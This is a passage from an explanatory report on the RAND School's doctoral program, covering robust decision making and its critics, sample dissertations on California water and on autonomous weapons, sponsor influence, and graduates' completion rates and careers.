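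RDM allows rules other than minimax regret. An analyst might instead count the futures in which a plan's regret stays below some acceptable level. If that level is 35, B is acceptable in both futures and the others in only one each. If it is 20, every plan is acceptable in exactly one future, so the plans tie. An agency might also care about an absolute standard. If the law required a value of at least 65 when rainfall declines, only C would qualify, whatever its regret in the other future. The choice of rule depends partly on what the agency values, so it belongs in the framing step, where the participants can debate it.

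### Who chooses the futures?

The main objection to RDM is that its results depend on which futures and models the analyst includes. In the example, the analyst might add a third future in which rainfall holds up but construction costs soar, making A worth 80, B 30 and C 10. B's largest regret would rise to 50, while A's would stay at 45. A would now win, even though the first two futures are unchanged and nobody has said that the third is likely.

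Counting failures has a similar weakness. If RAND had included more dry futures in the water study, the 2005 plan would have failed more often. The conditions from the third step depend less on which futures are included, because they are based on how much drier the region must become before the plan fails, and extra dry cases need not change that. They still depend on the model, though. If the model leaves out earthquakes, no number of runs will show that an earthquake could cut off imported water.

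Defenders of RDM can reply that conventional forecasts depend just as much on assumptions and make them harder to see. Their best example is federal terrorism insurance, which Congress was considering renewing in 2007. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury estimated that the program would cost taxpayers money. Both assumed that without it, Congress would pay nothing to uninsured property owners after a large attack. RAND varied that payment from nothing to all of the uninsured losses and ran its model on thousands of combinations of 17 uncertain factors. In RAND's model, the program saved taxpayers money across a wide range of assumptions, and the two agencies would have reached the opposite conclusion if they had assumed almost any payment above zero.

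Congress renewed the program, and Lempert and colleagues say the analysis contributed significantly to the debate, though they are judging their own method and Congress may have had other reasons. The example answers only part of the objection. A reader who distrusts RAND's conclusion can see which assumption to challenge, but RAND still measured the likelihood of a large attack against the estimates of one company, Risk Management Solutions, and a different model of how insurers behave might have shifted the point where savings became losses.

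In *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, Lempert (2025) recommends using several models and involving the public and decision-makers in the analysis. This makes it less likely that one analyst's blind spot determines the result, but a commissioned study may not have the time and money for it. It also gives the sponsor a say in which futures to test, and an agency may be reluctant to examine those in which it performs badly. The Inland Empire agency did agree to examine such futures, and its 200 included some in which it missed its own recycling and groundwater targets.

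## How project work becomes a dissertation, and what graduates go on to do

A RAND project ends with a report to the sponsor, but a doctoral student also has to write a dissertation. The school tells applicants that projects provide "a foundation" for it. Students still have a good deal more work to do, because projects are meant to give sponsors a usable answer by a deadline, and a dissertation has to show that an individual student can do original research.

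### From a project to a degree

Suppose a student spends two years on a study of how higher charges affect insured patients. The sponsor wants to know how much money a new charge would save. While preparing tables, the student notices that rural patients cut back on care far more than others. The sponsor did not ask about this and the team has no time to pursue it, so the student could make it a dissertation question.

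The student then needs a faculty committee. Most of the faculty are RAND researchers, so the leader of the insurance study might be an obvious person to ask. American doctoral students normally present a proposal to their committee before doing most of the research, and later defend the finished work. The proposal is especially useful at RAND because the student and committee can use it to separate the student's work from the team's. The committee supervises, reviews and approves the dissertation, which RAND publishes in a series separate from its research reports.

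In this example, the project could supply cleaned insurance records, a working model, experienced advisers and introductions to officials at the sponsoring agency. The student would have to add the rural question, a review of earlier research on it, and a method that separates the effect of the charge from other causes, such as the closure of a local hospital. The committee has to judge the student's own contribution, even if five people built the model.

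The sponsor pays for hours on its own study, so it would pay for the rural analysis only if the project leader wanted that in the report. For the rest of the work, the student has to use savings, work unpaid in the evenings or win a separate award. The school has offered competitive dissertation funding, and some students find money elsewhere. In 2006, for example, Hilary Rhodes received a $20,000 dissertation fellowship for work on promoting student engagement, according to the Haynes Foundation's *Grant Detail*.

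### A dissertation on California's water

In *New Methods for Identifying Robust Long-Term Water Resources Management Strategies for California*, Groves (2006) asked how California could plan its water supply for several decades when nobody knew how large the coming problems would be and the people affected disagreed about what a good outcome was. RAND developed robust decision making (RDM) for such conditions.

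Groves first built a model that generated numerical scenarios of California's future water demand. He then applied RDM to a simplified version of Southern California, comparing ways to increase supply or reduce demand. He mainly showed that the method could help with long-term water planning. Simplifying the region made sense for a dissertation, since one student could hardly have modeled every reservoir and contract, but it meant that no water agency could adopt his results directly.

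RAND does not name a project or grant in its summary of the dissertation, so there is no documented link to Groves's paid work. There was probably some connection. Groves had finished the text by September 2005, and according to a RAND bibliography, by April 2006 he had published an article on the method in *Management Science* with the method's developers, Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steve Bankes. He had presumably been working near them for some time.

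Groves and Lempert later returned to California's water in *A New Analytic Method for Finding Policy-Relevant Scenarios* (2007). They ran computer models many times and used statistics to find the scenarios that mattered most to decision-makers' choices. RAND says its work with the Inland Empire Utilities Agency was part of a multiyear project sponsored by the National Science Foundation.

Groves stayed at RAND. An undated World Bank profile, *David Groves*, describes him as codirector of RAND's Water and Climate Resilience Center. At the time, he was leading a project to help the Delta Stewardship Council, a California agency, decide which levees to invest in. Whether or not a sponsor had paid for any of his dissertation, it was therefore close to the work he later did for sponsors.

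### A dissertation on autonomous weapons

In *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), a doctoral student asked whether autonomous weapons, military robots controlled by AI algorithms, make war more likely. The student developed a framework for how leaders decide to use force when a new technology becomes available, and built it into a game-theoretic model of two major powers confronting each other over a third country. In the model, each side's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

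The dissertation concludes that autonomous weapons may make war more likely by improving an attacker's chance of success, lowering the economic cost of fighting or increasing its political benefits. None of these effects is certain, but each would give rivals of the United States slightly more reason to attack.

A much simpler calculation shows how small changes can affect whether a rival attacks. Suppose the rival values winning at 100, has a 40 percent chance of winning, and expects losses of 50 from a war. Its expected gain is 0.4 × 100 − 50 = −10, so it does not attack. If robots raise its chance to 45 percent and reduce its expected losses to 40, the expected gain becomes 45 − 40 = 5, and attacking looks worthwhile. If American advances then reduce the rival's chance to 35 percent, the expected gain falls to −5. These numbers are invented, and the calculation leaves out the rival's uncertainty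 about whether the United States would fight at all.

Given that uncertainty, the author advises the United States to favor technology that improves its prospects in a war and makes mobilizing cheaper over technology that makes the fighting itself cheaper. This would make its commitment to the third country more credible and so help deter an attack, presumably because a country can mobilize while its rival is still deciding, whereas savings on the fighting come after deterrence has failed.

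The author also examined Russian public opinion and found that robotic technology had no significant effect on support for a hypothetical military intervention. Moral arguments had the most influence. The result on robots weakens one of the three mechanisms, at least in Russia, because a leader who expects political benefits from using robots would normally hope for public approval. Those benefits might still come from elsewhere, such as the armed forces or a governing party.

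Angela O'Mahony chaired the committee, whose other members were Todd Helmus and Justin Grana. RAND does not identify a project or sponsor behind the dissertation. Its closeness to RAND's defense research is weak evidence of a link to a RAND project, since many students presumably come to RAND because they are already interested in defense. The author submitted the dissertation in August 2023, almost three years before RAND published it, so it is an example of AI policy research from 2023 despite its publication date.

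A recent AI project offers better evidence of a student's involvement, though not of a resulting dissertation. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Abilities to Process and Understand Technical Policy Reports* (Abdurahaman, Puri and colleagues, 2026) develops a benchmark, or standard test, for AI models that read policy research. Mohammad Ahmadi, one of its four authors, is a doctoral fellow in the school's technology stream with an interest in large language models, according to the IBM Center for The Business of Government's *Mohammad Ahmadi*.

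The team suggested extending the benchmark to other policy subjects and to claims that require a model to compare several reports. A student could build on the existing test to turn either idea into a dissertation chapter. It is unclear whether Ahmadi did so, or was still a student when the report appeared.

### Do sponsors shape the topics?

Students may be drawn toward whatever sponsors are paying for. RAND's best reply is its argument in the union case that students can choose any research area and work with any faculty members, according to Thelen and colleagues.

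Students can choose only among the projects that exist. Peterson's lists the faculty's research subjects as education, defense policy, health, labor and population, and justice, so a student interested in hospitals or policing should find a suitable project. A student who wants to study how small museums set their ticket prices may have to earn a fellowship on an unrelated project, then collect data for the dissertation alone. Nothing forbids such a topic, but it takes more time, and some students will switch to one that existing projects cover.

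The faculty committee, not the sponsor, approves a dissertation, which gives students some protection once they have chosen a subject. RAND also states that its publications do not necessarily reflect the opinions of its clients and sponsors. Still, committee members who are RAND researchers may need the same sponsors to fund their next study, and they might discourage a student from criticizing a major client, perhaps unintentionally. There is no evidence that this has happened, but including a committee member from outside RAND would reduce the risk.

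Two dissertations are too few to show how strongly funding affects dissertation topics. A better test would compare the subjects of all the school's dissertations with RAND's funded projects in the same years, and with dissertations from university policy programs. If a sudden increase in federal spending on a subject led to more dissertations about it at RAND than elsewhere, sponsorship would be a likely reason.

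### Restricted data and lost time

Access to data can draw students to a project, but they may not be free to use that data in a dissertation. For example, an agency might give RAND patient records for one study under an agreement that limits who may see them and for what purpose. A student would then need permission to use the records in a dissertation. If the agency refused, or required RAND to destroy the records when the study ended, the student could lose two years of preparation. Classified information is even harder to use because RAND publishes its dissertations.

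A student can avoid much of this by choosing a method that needs less sensitive material. For example, a student can build a simplified model of Southern California's water or a game-theoretic model of war largely from public information and explicit assumptions. But a student who wants to know what happened to particular patients needs their records, and would be wise to settle the permissions before the committee approves the proposal.

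Paid work also takes time away from writing the dissertation. In the earlier hypothetical example, a student had to work 100 days for a $30,000 fellowship. If a year has about 230 working days, that leaves 130 for courses, examinations and the dissertation. That may be enough if the days are predictable, but it is harder to write a long argument when a sponsor wants new tables and the project leader wants a revised draft in the same week.

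A $20,000 award like Rhodes's would replace about 67 days' pay at that example's rate of $300 a day. However, a student with an outside grant could still have to complete the days of project work that the degree requires. The school's own awards are competitive, and students who do not win one may have to do more paid work just when they most need time to write.

There is little testimony about how students manage this, and the two who spoke publicly during the union campaign did not mention their dissertations. RAND could also argue that project work saves time by helping students find a question and learn the methods sooner. That is plausible for a student whose project and dissertation overlap, but much less so for the student studying museums.

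### How many students finish, and how quickly?

The school had awarded about 400 doctorates by August 2018, or roughly nine a year since the first in 1974. More recent annual figures are about twice that. The Princeton Review lists 20 research doctorates in one year, with total enrollment of 182, and Peterson's has a similar number.

| Source | Date | Doctorates in one year | New students in one year |
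|---|---|---|---|
| UPI | 2002 | 9 | About 20 |
| Peterson's | Undated, but names a dean who left in 2021 | 19 | 22 |
| The Princeton Review | Undated | 20 | Not listed |

These sources don't include the data needed to calculate a completion rate, which would require following one entering class until every member has graduated or left. Dividing 19 doctorates by 22 new students gives 86 percent, and the same calculation for 2002 gives 45 percent, but these figures compare students from different entering classes. Each year's graduates entered several years earlier, when the class may have been larger or smaller.

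Counts of all degrees are even less useful, because a doctoral student who earns an M.Phil. on the way to a PhD would appear twice, usually in different years.

Time-to-degree figures are also easy to misread. Stanford University counts the time since a student entered the doctoral program, including any leave of absence but excluding an earlier master's program. Programs that commonly require a master's degree may therefore look faster. By this measure, a student who spends two years on a master's elsewhere and five at RAND is counted as finishing in five years, a year sooner than a student who enters another school with a bachelor's degree and finishes in six, even though the RAND student spent seven years in graduate school.

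This matters at RAND because most of its students in 2002 already had a master's degree or a doctorate, according to UPI. Its program of about five years may be no faster than a six-year university program. There is no reliable public figure for how long students actually take.

Better data should exist, because WSCUC requires the institutions it accredits to publish retention and graduation measures and evidence of student learning. For the RAND School, WSCUC directs readers to the school's job placement page. Placement figures can help applicants, but they normally leave out students who never graduated. WSCUC has found that the school complies with its standards and plans its next visit for fall 2030. Compliance does not show whether RAND's students do better than those at other accredited schools.

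### Jobs and the problem of selection

In 2002, Dean Robert Klitgaard told UPI that the school's graduates had a strong record of finding employment, and UPI gave examples of successful careers. Kenneth Thorpe, who graduated in 1985, became a deputy assistant secretary in the US health department and later held a chair at Emory University. Philip Romero, a 1988 graduate, advised California's governor on economics and became dean of a business school. Yilmaz Arguden, who was at RAND in the early 1980s, became chief economic adviser to Turkey's prime minister.

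Two other graduates, Mark Albrecht and Scott Pace, each served as executive secretary of the US National Space Council, which is unusual for so small a school. But these positions came well after the graduates' first jobs, and lists of prominent alumni do not show what most graduates do. The school also says its funding "can enable" students to graduate without debt, but this is hard to assess without knowing how many do.

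Other policy schools publish more specific results. According to Ohio State University's *Doctoral Job Candidates and Placements*, half of the PhD graduates from its public affairs school get a tenure-track position within three years, and 90 percent have a research or teaching job within one year. The same measures might be unfair to RAND, since a graduate who joins a health department may not have wanted to be a professor. Tom Palmer of the Cato Institute thought RAND's doctorate was mainly about the practical skills of policy analysis, whereas most other doctoral students wanted to teach at universities.

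Selection would remain a problem even if the measures were identical. RAND reported more than 1,500 pre-applications, 150 full applications and about 30 new students a year. Peterson's lists 136 applicants, of whom the school accepted 40, or 29 percent. The school chooses people with good prospects, many of whom already have another graduate degree. They might have had impressive careers after attending almost any policy school, and none of the published results adjust for this.

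A fairer comparison would follow everyone the school accepted. In Peterson's figures, 22 of the 40 accepted applicants enrolled. Over ten years at that rate, 220 people would enroll and 180 would turn RAND down, and researchers could compare the jobs of the two groups. The groups would still differ, since people who turn RAND down may be keener on university careers or have better offers. But they would be much more alike than RAND's graduates and the average policy PhD, and the comparison could include those who enrolled and never finished.
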